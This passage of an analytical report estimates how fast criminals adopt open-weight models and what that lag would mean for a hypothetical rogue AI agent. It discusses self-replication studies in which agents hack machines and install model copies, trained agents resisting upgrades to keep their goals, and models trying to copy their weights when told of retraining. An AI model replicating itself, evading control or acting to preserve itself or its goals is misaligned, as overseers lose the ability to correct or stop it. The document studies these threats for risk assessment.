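
The table contains five tools. With so few, one more early discovery could change the picture, and the direction of that error is known. The first criminal use of a model is the earliest date among all the criminals who ever used it,

*F* = min(*F*₁, *F*₂, …, *F*ₙ).

Researchers see only some of the *n* users, so the earliest use they find can be later than the true first use, but never earlier. Somebody who downloads a model and writes phishing emails with it at home, for example, posts no advert and appears in no study. The measured lags for first use are therefore too long by an unknown amount.

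A different effect makes some of these lags too short. A case enters the record only once a researcher has found it, so a recent model can appear only if criminals took it up quickly. The Indiana team stopped collecting adverts on 12 October 2023, twelve weeks after Meta released Llama 2, so their study could not have included a tool that adopted Llama 2 a year after its release. Cato's report has the same limitation for Gemma 3. Models that criminals never adopted are missing altogether, although their lag is in a sense infinite. The newest models in any such table therefore have short lags partly because of when the table was compiled.

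Sellers' false claims can make the measured lag too long or too short. In their later study, Lin and colleagues mention EscapeGPT among the tools reported to run on GPT-J, but their earlier study had traced it to GPT-3.5. EscapeGPT appeared in August 2023, so accepting the GPT-J report would add a 26-month lag for an open-weight model that the tool probably never used. The GPT-J row for WormGPT also relies on its seller's claim.

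Researchers also tend to find the sellers who advertise. Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* reports that the tool's creator keeps an official website, a GitHub page with documentation and a YouTube channel with walkthroughs, and says the tool is for ethical hacking. A careful gang that built a tool for its own use would do none of this. It isn't obvious whether such a gang would adopt new models faster than the sellers do, because it would have more to gain from a capable model but no customers to impress with a new one.

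The last distortion arises because reporters and researchers look for names that readers know. The Decoder wrote in 2025 that criminals were upgrading WormGPT, and CyberInsider's *Malicious AI tools can generate ransomware payloads on the fly* called WormGPT 4 the latest evolution of a model based on GPT-J. Nobody has shown any link between the sellers who placed the WormGPT adverts of June 2023, October 2024, February 2025 and September 2025, so the average gap of nine months between adverts doesn't show how often criminals upgrade a product.

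### A range for first users and another for typical ones

Criminals probably first use an open-weight model that runs on modest hardware between about a week and three months after its release. The upper end is fairly firm for popular models because it is based on two separate cases, FreedomGPT and Nytheon AI, with good evidence of the underlying model. Given when the researchers looked, these were probably fast cases, so the range can't be assumed to hold for models that attracted little interest or that need a data centre. The lower end is inferred from how soon hobbyists release uncensored and compressed versions, which can be within two or three days. A criminal who follows those releases could start at once, but no one has documented a criminal using a downloaded model that quickly.

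When someone else runs the model, the first users can start within days. Sysdig's dates for the proxies are precise and come from public software changes, but they cover only one maintainer, two famous models and users who mostly wanted role-play.

A typical criminal user is probably using a model between eight months and two years old. For the newest model in each of the table's five tools, the lags are 24, 3, 10, 3 and 8 months, with a median of eight. Most of these tools were new and their makers had just chosen a model, so operators of older tools are likely to be further behind. The two-year figure comes from the web services that were still using a Llama 2 derivative in mid-2025.

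The evidence for this second range is much weaker than for the first. Most of those web services offered erotic role-play, for which an old model may be good enough, and the exposed servers belong mainly to people with no criminal purpose. Typical users may also be the wrong group for measuring model age, since many have a stolen or jailbroken account with a closed model and never need to choose an open-weight one.

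## How far behind the best models would an agent with that delay be?

Suppose that a rogue agent adopts new open-weight models as slowly as criminals do. Whether it really would is a separate question, but the assumption makes it possible to calculate how far the agent would trail the best closed model. Three periods matter, all in months:

- *g* is the open-closed gap on the day a new open-weight model comes out.
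- *a* is the agent's adoption lag.
- *T* is the interval between one switch and the next.

(The formula for the age of a model in use had *g* and *d* in it too. Both letters have new meanings from here on.)

Suppose an agent switches to an open-weight model that came out *a* months earlier and, when released, matched the best closed model from *g* months before that. Right after switching, the agent is *g* + *a* months behind. It then keeps that model for *T* months while closed models improve, so the distance grows steadily to *g* + *a* + *T* just before the next switch. The average is *g* + *a* + *T*/2. With a gap (*g*) of four months, an adoption lag (*a*) of three and a year between switches (*T*), the agent would be 7 months behind after each switch, 19 months behind before the next one, and 13 on average. This assumes that good open-weight models keep coming out at a steady pace and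 that the gap stays the same.

### The size of the open-closed gap

The best general estimate of *g* is about four months, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in May 2026. Epoch AI combines models' scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the leading closed model was not clearly better. To judge this, they resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. If the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples, they treated it as having caught up.

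That test is generous to open-weight models. When the researchers required a strictly higher score, the average gap rose to six months. The eight-point gap they found also suggests a longer delay, since it is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

A smaller error in the opposite direction comes from how Epoch AI averaged the gap. It included every day, even those when the leading open-weight model was already weeks old, whereas *g* is the gap on release day. Its published scores suggest that the leading open-weight model was about a month old on average in that period. The gap at release was therefore nearer three months on the generous test and five on the strict one, so four months is a reasonable round estimate.

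A more recent case shows the difference between the two ways of counting. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best public closed model when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, but it was 93 days behind. An agent that had switched to it on the first day would have fallen another 29 days behind while waiting for a better open-weight model.

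UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best models at hacking. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against whole networks, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. It warns against applying the cyber results to other abilities.

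Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached similar figures that month. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched closed models four months older on cyber tasks and six months older overall. The latest cyber estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October, which found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

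The true gap is probably somewhat larger than these comparisons suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two. A possible explanation is that developers tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, and CAISI's results fit that. GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent on a well-known public test of software engineering, and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On an unpublished software test that CAISI wrote, they scored 42 and 78. Closed developers also keep some of their best models back, and an index can't include models that nobody outside the company has been allowed to test. The LessWrong analysis mentions one possible error in the opposite direction, which is that companies hosting open-weight models sometimes run them badly and make them look worse than they are.

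### What the delay does to an agent's abilities

Months behind are hard to interpret without knowing how fast the best models improve. Researchers often measure this by the length of the tasks that a model can complete, counted as the time a human expert would need. Call the time in which that length doubles *d*. If the best closed model can handle tasks of length *H*(*t*) at time *t*, an agent *L* months behind can handle only *H*(*t* − *L*), and the ratio between the two is

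*H*(*t*) / *H*(*t* − *L*) = 2^(*L*/*d*).

This ratio is the agent's shortfall factor. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a doubling time of roughly eight months for cyber tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that later models improved even faster. Four months is a reasonable round value for an example.

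The table uses *g* = 4 and *d* = 4. It includes an adoption lag of zero, for an agent that switches on release day, and three lags based on criminals' use of open-weight models. These three are the upper end of the range for first users, the delay of the seller who advertised a Mixtral tool, and WormGPT's delay with GPT-J. The last column assumes a year between switches, which is a guess because nobody has measured how often criminals replace the model in a working tool.

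| Adoption lag (months) | Months behind just after a switch | Shortfall factor just after a switch | Shortfall factor just before the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 7 | 3.4 | 27 |
| 10 | 14 | 11 | 91 |
| 24 | 28 | 128 | 1,024 |

A factor of 11 means that when the best closed model can do a job that takes an expert 22 hours, the agent can do one that takes about two hours.

The same delay leaves an agent much less far behind when the best models improve slowly. If the doubling time *d* is 8 months, the agent with a ten-month adoption lag has a shortfall factor of 2^(14/8), or about 3.4 instead of 11.

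These numbers are an illustration rather than a forecast, because *g* comes from a general index, *d* from cyber tasks, and *a* from a handful of criminal tools. A model that is four months behind on one of these measures may be much further behind on another. Kimi K3, for instance, was 95 days behind at release on Raschka's index, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was far behind the leading American models on tests of writing exploits.

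*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* avoids part of the problem by measuring *g* and *d* on the same tasks. It found that the open-weight model GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the best closed models, and that task length had doubled every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. An agent with no adoption lag would then have a shortfall factor of 2, as in the table. With the ten-month lag, the factor would be 6.7, well below the table's 11 but still large.

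In the same study, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex more tokens on the tasks it had failed, and the length of task it could manage rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That 3.4-fold increase equals the entire shortfall of an agent with a three-month adoption lag. An agent without the computing power to use many tokens might lose as much from that as from running an old model.

The last row of the table is the least reliable because it extends a steady trend across more than two years. Models can also change in ways that a lag in days doesn't capture. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that companies pay for. Yet R1 was only about a month further behind the best models at its release than Kimi K3 was at its own.

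### A fixed distance behind

An agent that relies on passive upgrading can't catch up with the best closed models. As long as *g*, *a*, *T* and *d* stay the same, it repeatedly falls behind and partly recovers, but never gets closer than *g* + *a* months. Even an agent that switches instantly stays *g* months behind. To get closer, it would have to do its own research, steal a closed model or find a way to use one.

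The gap in hours keeps growing even though the ratio is constant. If the agent with a three-month adoption lag has just switched models when the best closed model can handle a 16-hour task, the agent can handle a task of just under five hours, a gap of 11 hours. Eight months later, if the agent has just switched again, the best closed model can handle a 64-hour task and the agent a 19-hour one, a gap of 45 hours.

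But the agent's own abilities have quadrupled in those eight months. If an ability is dangerous regardless of what anyone else can do, the agent will eventually get it through passive upgrading. This will happen between *g* + *a* and *g* + *a* + *T* months after the best closed model gets it, depending on when the agent next switches models.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview was the first that could build sophisticated, working cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer. Their finding doesn't contradict Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap, because GLM-5.3 could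 have these abilities and still be weaker than Mythos Preview.

GLM-5.3 was out by late August, so an agent with a three-month adoption lag could have been running it by late November 2026, and one with a ten-month lag could be running it by late June 2027. Both would need expensive hardware, because the largest open-weight models run on data-centre processors. For an agent limited to a consumer graphics card, *g* is larger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 analysis that found that models small enough for such cards matched the best models within a year or less. If *g* were 12 months, even an agent with no adoption lag would have a shortfall factor of 8.

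Other dangers depend on how the agent compares with its opponents. UK AISI describes the open-closed gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before others can exploit them. But few hospitals or small companies defend themselves with the best model available. If a defender is *b* months behind the best closed model, the agent's shortfall against that defender is only 2^((*L* − *b*)/*d*). For example, an agent 14 months behind would have a shortfall factor of 1.4 against a defender 12 months behind.

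The open-closed gap makes up a smaller share of an agent's total delay the longer the agent takes to adopt new models. An agent with no adoption lag trails the best models only by that gap, so developers who hold back their open releases directly hold back the agent. An agent with a 24-month lag is 28 months behind, and the gap accounts for only four of those months. If open-weight models caught up with closed ones, that agent's shortfall factor would fall from 128 to 64.

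### If developers stop releasing

The agent depends on companies it has no connection with to publish strong open-weight models. If they stopped, it would keep the models it had but fall another month behind every month. With a doubling time of four months, a year without a better release would make the factor by which it trails the best models eight times as large.

One developer is enough to prevent this, because the agent needs only the best open-weight model. When a company closes its models, the agent loses nothing as long as another company publishes something equally good. A company that publishes a weaker open-weight model doesn't help the agent. Meta's flagship model Muse Spark was closed when it came out in April 2026. Meta later published an open-weight version, and The Indian Express' *Meta's open-weight gambit points to AI's changing global play* reports that it scored below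 Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 on a test of coding agents. Amazon's Ergo, published on 1 December, was the strongest American open-weight model but was 175 days behind the best closed model on Raschka's index.

Alibaba has moved towards closed models. For over a year, it has withheld the weights of some of its strongest models while publishing those of smaller ones. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, from spring 2026, as available only through an API. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the larger Qwen 4 model is also API-only.

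The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so one cause could hold back several developers at once. Tom's Hardware describes two such causes. The United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and the developer of the GLM models has reportedly delayed releases as a result. American companies are also trying harder to prevent distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap between open-weight models and the best models could grow from between three and six months to about nine months. For an agent with a three-month adoption lag, a nine-month gap would raise the shortfall factor from 3.4 to 8.

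The evidence on whether the gap is already widening is mixed. On the current version of one widely used index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 points and the leading closed model scores 65. On the index Raschka uses, which its makers designed for comparisons over time, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a shorter gap at release than Kimi K3 or DeepSeek R1.

Such changes to the best models would affect an agent with modest hardware less. It would depend on small models like Qwen3.8-27B, which belongs to the family that most hobbyists use for their uncensored versions. Alibaba could stop publishing these too, but other companies also release small models. In late 2026 the American company Thinking Machines released a small open-weight model that scored the same as Qwen3.8-27B on the index that Tom's Hardware cites.

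## Would an autonomous agent upgrade faster or slower than criminals do?

How fast an autonomous agent upgrades depends mostly on whether its goals come from its written instructions or from the training of the model it runs on. If they come from its instructions, the agent could probably move to a new open-weight model within a week or two of release, sooner than nearly all criminals, as long as it can pay for a computer. If they come from training, the agent risks losing them by switching to a better model, so it may wait for years or never switch. Several smaller differences also matter, some making agents faster than criminals and others making them slower.

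### Delays that an agent might avoid

Criminals may be slow to upgrade because a better model would help them little. A phishing email only has to fool some of the people who receive it, and older models can write one that does. If so, the median lag of eight months across the five dated tools partly reflects weak demand. An agent would have more use for a better model, because it would have to earn money, run servers and avoid discovery for weeks with nobody to correct its mistakes.

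Sellers can also rely on a brand name such as WormGPT, and they lose little by keeping an old backend model that customers can't see. An agent working for itself would fail at more jobs if its model were weak. Like weak demand, this suggests that agents would upgrade faster than criminals' record implies.

It's less clear what criminals' preference for closed models implies, because an agent might share it. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a LessWrong post from March 2026 about agents that copy themselves, predicted that the earliest such agents would use leading commercial models through an API, because open-weight models were still bad at long tasks. An agent with working accounts would probably ignore open-weight releases, as many criminals do. Once it lost those accounts, it might have no stolen keys to fall back on, and it would need an open-weight model immediately.

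An agent's clearest advantage over criminals is that it could check for new models every hour and test them without a break. Inattention and lack of urgency probably explain much of the ten months between Mixtral's release and the advert for the tool built on it, and software can avoid both.

An agent can install a model quickly. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a May 2026 study by Palisade Research, an agent took 30 to 60 minutes to break into a machine and get a model running on it.

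Finding out whether the new model is better takes longer. Suppose the old model completes a certain job in a share *p*₁ of attempts and the new one in a share *p*₂. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the agent needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

attempts with each model. For success rates of 19 and 33 per cent, *n* is 150. If the agent already has records of the old model's attempts, and each new attempt takes an hour on a machine that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, the test takes about six days and costs $150 to $300. An agent could skip the test and trust published scores, but developers tune their models to public benchmarks.

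### What an agent would have to do without help

Criminals already have identity documents, bank accounts and computers, but an agent has to get the equivalent by itself, which could delay or prevent an upgrade. *Personality Self-Replicators* lists ways agents have tried to earn money, including prediction markets, gig work and launching cryptocurrency tokens. Many attempts fail, but some succeed.

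The Palisade researchers put the rent for one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, at $1 to $2 an hour, or $730 to $1,460 a month. An agent that can earn this can adopt any new model that fits on an A100 without spending more. The largest open-weight model they used needed two of the newer H100 processors at $5 to $8 an hour, four to five times as much. So an agent could adopt small models very quickly but never be able to afford large ones.

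UK AISI's *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, April 2025) was an early attempt to measure whether agents could do these things. It tested five models on 201 tasks that covered acquiring resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, installing a copy on new computers, and keeping it running. According to the Palisade study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of passing within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. That standard is lenient, because a model with a chance *p* of passing on one attempt has a 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ chance of passing at least once in ten, which exceeds one half once *p* is above 6.7 per cent. That is enough for an agent that can retry unnoticed, but an agent that loses its account after a single mistake needs a higher success rate.

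RepliBench also scored each skill separately. An agent that succeeded 90 per cent of the time in each of the four areas would get through all four only 66 per cent of the time, if success in one area were independent of success in the others. The Palisade researchers cite a later UK AISI report in which the success rate on replication rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. UK AISI saw no model try to copy itself spontaneously in those evaluations.

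The Palisade study tested the steps together. In each run, the researchers gave an agent one prompt and the address of a machine they had built with one easily exploited security flaw and no defences. The agent had to break in, copy over a model and its scaffold, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. The success rate excludes runs in which the model refused the task, but the table also shows the rate with those runs included.

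| Model | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (open-weight) | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open-weight) | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
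| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (closed) | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |

The closed models could not copy their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81 per cent for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well an agent can install an open-weight model on a new machine, which is most of the mechanical work of an upgrade. In a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, although nobody had suggested this.

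But copying itself does not give an agent a better model. In the longest experiment, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help, and the last copy was no more capable than the first. A population could grow this way for years and improve only by changing its scaffold.

The table also includes a small comparison of Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.6-35B, which have the same number of parameters and were run on the same hardware with the same scaffold. The older model gained full control of the target in 36 per cent of its runs and the newer one in 81 per cent. The newer model also made four working copies and the older one none, though a result like that would come up about one time in twelve even if the two were equally good. An agent that had switched from the older model to the newer one would have become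 much better at breaking in without needing more hardware.

All of this happened on easy targets, whereas machines outside the laboratory usually have defences. An agent would also first have to find vulnerable servers with suitable graphics processors, and the researchers think this search is probably the main obstacle.

An agent that switches to a new model also needs a scaffold that works with it, but its scaffold was fitted to the old one. The Palisade researchers used one scaffold for the largest Qwen model, another for the smaller ones and a third for the closed models. They had the Qwen models hand the copying over to a second agent, because a single agent would have run out of context. More of the largest Qwen model's runs failed at that handover than at any other step.

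The new model may even be worse at a skill the agent depends on. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could write a program that replicates and whose copies also replicate. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. One of those two was Qwen3.6 27B, but its successor, Qwen3.8 27B, failed, though that may be bad luck. All eighteen models that the researchers compressed to 4 bits and ran on their own computers failed.

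A seller whose new backend works badly gets complaints and switches back, but an agent whose new backend can't operate the scaffold may have nobody to switch it back. The agent would be wise to run both models until it has confirmed that the new one works, which means paying for two machines in the meantime. These problems make an upgrade slower and riskier, but they should add weeks rather than months for an agent that has the money.

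### Why an agent might not want a better model

Criminals keep their goals when they change models, but an agent might not. If its goals come from how its developer trained the model, they are somewhere in the weights, so replacing the weights replaces the goals too.

The argument that this would hold an agent back is older than language models. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) argued that a system pursuing almost any goal has a strong reason to improve itself, because an improvement benefits it for the rest of its existence. But if the change subtly altered its goals, the system would work against its present goals for just as long. His example is an agent that loves books and, after a careless or malicious modification, burns them. He concluded that such systems would deliberate before changing themselves and would protect their utility functions (numerical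 rankings of outcomes that represent their goals). He still expected them to improve themselves, and thought trying to stop them was hopeless.

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that an AI deciding whether to create a more capable successor faces the same danger from it that humans face from advanced AI. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, takes the usual case for that danger largely from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A very capable system can have any goal, most goals give it reasons to preserve itself and gather resources, and it is hard to give a system exactly the goals one intends. Salib uses words like "fear" as metaphors, and his argument requires only that the system acts as if it had goals.

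In his example, an AI that makes paper clips considers building a better version of itself. If it gives its successor a different goal, such as collecting steel, the two will compete for resources. If it copies over its own training objective, the successor may get credit only for the clips it makes itself, so the two still compete. Even if both share one objective and one score, they may learn to value different things. The first AI may have learned to value bending metal because bending earned it rewards, while the successor finds casting more efficient and learns to value that. The first AI would regard a world full of cast paper clips as a failure. It can't simply pass on its preference for bending, because that is spread across billions of parameters in a form nobody can read. Exact copies avoid some of these problems, but they will still be rivals if each wants to make the clips itself.

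The problem is worse for an agent that upgrades passively by downloading new releases. The AI in Salib's example at least trains its own successor, whereas this agent gets a model that strangers trained for their own purposes. The mistake might also be permanent, because a successor with different goals would want to keep them, as Salib points out in a shorter version of the paper.

Salib expects most AIs to recognise this danger before they can improve themselves, and to be able to improve themselves before they can ensure that a successor shares their goals. An AI that gained these abilities in that order would wait. The order may not hold for passive upgrading. Downloading a model is far easier than doing AI research, so an agent could well be able to upgrade before it can see why it shouldn't. Salib also considers an AI that can improve itself before it recognises the danger, and expects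 it to keep doing so until it is capable enough to notice.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, argues that AIs will probably improve themselves anyway if they can, since being smarter helps with almost any aim. Salib doesn't dispute that greater ability is useful, so the disagreement is about whether the gain is worth the risk.

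A crude model shows how the trade-off could turn into a delay. Let *q* be the chance that a new model would pursue the agent's present goals, and suppose that otherwise it achieves nothing the agent values. If the old model achieves *V*₀ and the new one *V*₁, switching is worthwhile only when *q* × *V*₁ > *V*₀. Suppose also that what an agent achieves grows in proportion to the length of the tasks it can do, which doubles every *d* months. The agent will then wait

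*T* = *d* × log₂(1/*q*)

months between switches. With a doubling time of four months, an agent that gives a new model an even chance of sharing its goals waits four months, and one that puts the chance at 1 in 100 waits 27. The year between switches assumed in the earlier calculation of shortfall factors corresponds to a chance of one in eight. An agent would wait longer if it expected a successor with the wrong goals to work against it, and less long if it could test the new model thoroughly first.

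Even if most agents refused to switch to a better model, a few might switch, and the better model might help them spread faster. If a share *s* of agents switches and gains *k* extra doublings per month, they become the majority after log₂((1 − *s*)/*s*)/*k* months. If one agent in a hundred switches and gains half a doubling a month, that takes about 13 months. Caution in most agents would therefore only delay a large population's upgrade, but a single cautious agent might never upgrade.

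### An agent made of text files

The main reply to Salib is that an agent's identity need not depend on its model's weights. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents built with OpenClaw, a free, public framework that became popular in early 2026. Each agent differs from the others in about 50 kilobytes of text, which holds its personality, instructions and notes. The owner can connect the agent to any company's model. If such an agent has goals, they are mostly in that text, so a new model is a better tool for the same purposes, roughly as it is for a criminal.

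*Persona self replication experiment*, an April 2026 post on the same forum, applies this to Omohundro's argument that AIs will try to preserve themselves. Self-preservation should make an AI that identifies with its weights resist retirement and refuse an upgrade, but it should make an AI that identifies with the whole system of model, tools and memory seek more tools and a smarter model.

An agent's files don't fully determine how it behaves, because a model has to interpret them. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-122B refused the replication task in 77 of 124 runs, while Qwen3.6-35B never refused in 31. An agent that switched from the second model to the first would have its own instructions refused more than half the time. Hobbyists' uncensored versions mostly solve the refusal problem, but they don't prevent subtler changes. *Persona self replication experiment* reports that after OpenAI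 removed GPT-4o from its chat interface, some users tried to move characters they had grown attached to onto other models, which generally didn't work well. *Nine Models, One Soul* (2026) describes a hobbyist's informal test with an agent called Hexx, in which nine models read the same identity files and kept the same commitments but interpreted them differently.

Changes of this kind would affect what the agent does after an upgrade more than how soon it upgrades. Salib's AI hesitates to upgrade because it compares its successor's goals with its own. An agent that just follows its files makes no such comparison, and the next model will continue from the same files.

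### Two agents and one release

Two hypothetical agents each run Qwen3.6-27B on a rented A100 in the summer of 2026. The first, a trained agent, runs a copy of the model that somebody has trained on examples until it tries to accumulate cryptocurrency whatever the prompt. Its files contain only passwords and notes on how to use its tools. The second, an instructed agent, runs the ordinary uncensored model, and its files contain instructions to accumulate cryptocurrency and keep itself running.

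Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August 2026, and an uncensored version followed the next day. Suppose both agents download it, spend six days testing it on their usual jobs, and find that it does better than their current models.

The instructed agent changes one setting on 21 August, a week after the release. The new model reads the files and keeps collecting money. If the agent also relies on writing its own copying software, its tests should cover that task, given how Qwen3.8 27B did in the replication study.

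The trained agent has a harder choice because nothing in its files mentions cryptocurrency. The new model would probably behave as an ordinary assistant with some passwords and wait for a request, which is about as bad for the old model's goal as being shut down. The agent could train the new model on examples of its own behaviour, but it couldn't be sure the goal had carried over. The best option looks like keeping the old model in charge and giving the new one only the difficult subtasks, which would require a second machine. This would be a partial upgrade, because the old model would still do the planning.

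Real agents fall between these two. Language models mostly take their tasks from prompts, but training leaves some of them with preferences that resist change. The Palisade study cites an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, against 0.5 per cent in the control condition. Researchers have also found that models sometimes try to copy their weights elsewhere when told they will be replaced. Both experiments were designed to provoke this behaviour, so the results don't show how often it would occur in other situations.

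A rogue agent built from a public model and a prompt would be more like the instructed agent. A model that escaped from a laboratory because of its trained goals would be more like the trained one. It would also gain less from switching, because it would start out ahead of every open-weight model, and new releases would take the length of the open-closed gap to catch up.

### A test of moving between models

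*Persona self replication experiment* comes closer to an AI changing its own model than the replication studies do. The researchers took a persona from Reddit, defined by a long prompt about "becoming" and self-reference, and trained GPT-4o until it favoured that persona. The persona then discussed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 what a successor should preserve. Claude turned the discussion into specifications and used them to produce 50 conversations with the persona. The researchers trained a fresh copy of GPT-4o on those conversations, and later did the same with Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model.

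To test whether the persona had carried over, each model rated seven possible identities from −2 to +2 without the persona's prompt. Before the new training, GPT-4o rated the persona 1.08 points below the average of the other six. The newly trained copy rated it 1.38 points above. The Llama model hardly changed, from 0.25 to 0.42. The original then had to pick its own answer from pairs in which the other answer came from a successor given the persona's prompt. It chose correctly 58 per cent of the time against the GPT-4o successor and 52 per cent against the Llama one, where guessing would give 50.

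The researchers take this as a sign of faithful copying, but the test is weak evidence of that. With only 50 pairs, a score of 58 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 44 to 72 per cent. More importantly, when the other answer came from untrained GPT-4o with the persona's prompt, the original picked its own answer just 22 per cent of the time. It could tell the two apart and usually preferred the imitation, so a score near 50 per cent doesn't show that the successor was a good copy.

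The experiment also did not test upgrading. The first move was from GPT-4o to GPT-4o, and the researchers chose Llama to see whether the persona could move to a different architecture, not because Llama was better. They decided that the persona should move and gave it the training tools and a more capable helper, so they tested only whether it could survive a change of model with that much help. To test whether an agent would notice a better model and move to it without being told, researchers would have to leave the decision to the agent.

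### Agents that people upgrade

People will choose the models for some agents, and the record of how quickly criminals adopt new models applies most directly to those agents. Several experts who commented on the Palisade study in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents than about AI running wild on its own. Not everyone who chooses an agent's models is an ordinary criminal. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions an entrepreneur who wants to build and release self-copying agents because he finds the idea exciting.

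A human operator removes most of the obstacles that an agent faces alone. Operators can pay for machines, pass identity checks, repair a scaffold and go back to the old model if the new one fails. Their goals stay the same whatever model they use, so Salib's argument doesn't apply to them. But they may not bother to upgrade. The record suggests that people often pick a fairly recent model when they build a tool and then don't update it. If agents follow the same pattern, they will start out fairly up to date and then fall behind.

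Operators of agents may be more diligent about upgrading than sellers of chatbots, since a better model saves them work. The operator of the DeepSeek-based agent that broke into the telecoms provider mostly checked progress and set objectives, and a more capable model would have needed even less supervision. One operator could also upgrade many agents at once. PROMPTSPY's developers gave its operators a way to send new API keys to infected phones, and sending the name of a new model would be no harder.

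Police can attack the channel that delivers upgrades, although the effect may not last. In 2021, agencies from eight countries seized servers and made arrests to stop the Emotet malware, and it was spreading again within a year. If the operator of a group of agents went to prison or lost interest, as DarkGPT's owner may have done, the agents would be left with the last model they had received. They would then be rogue agents in the strict sense, and would keep upgrading only if their instructions told them to look for better models themselves.
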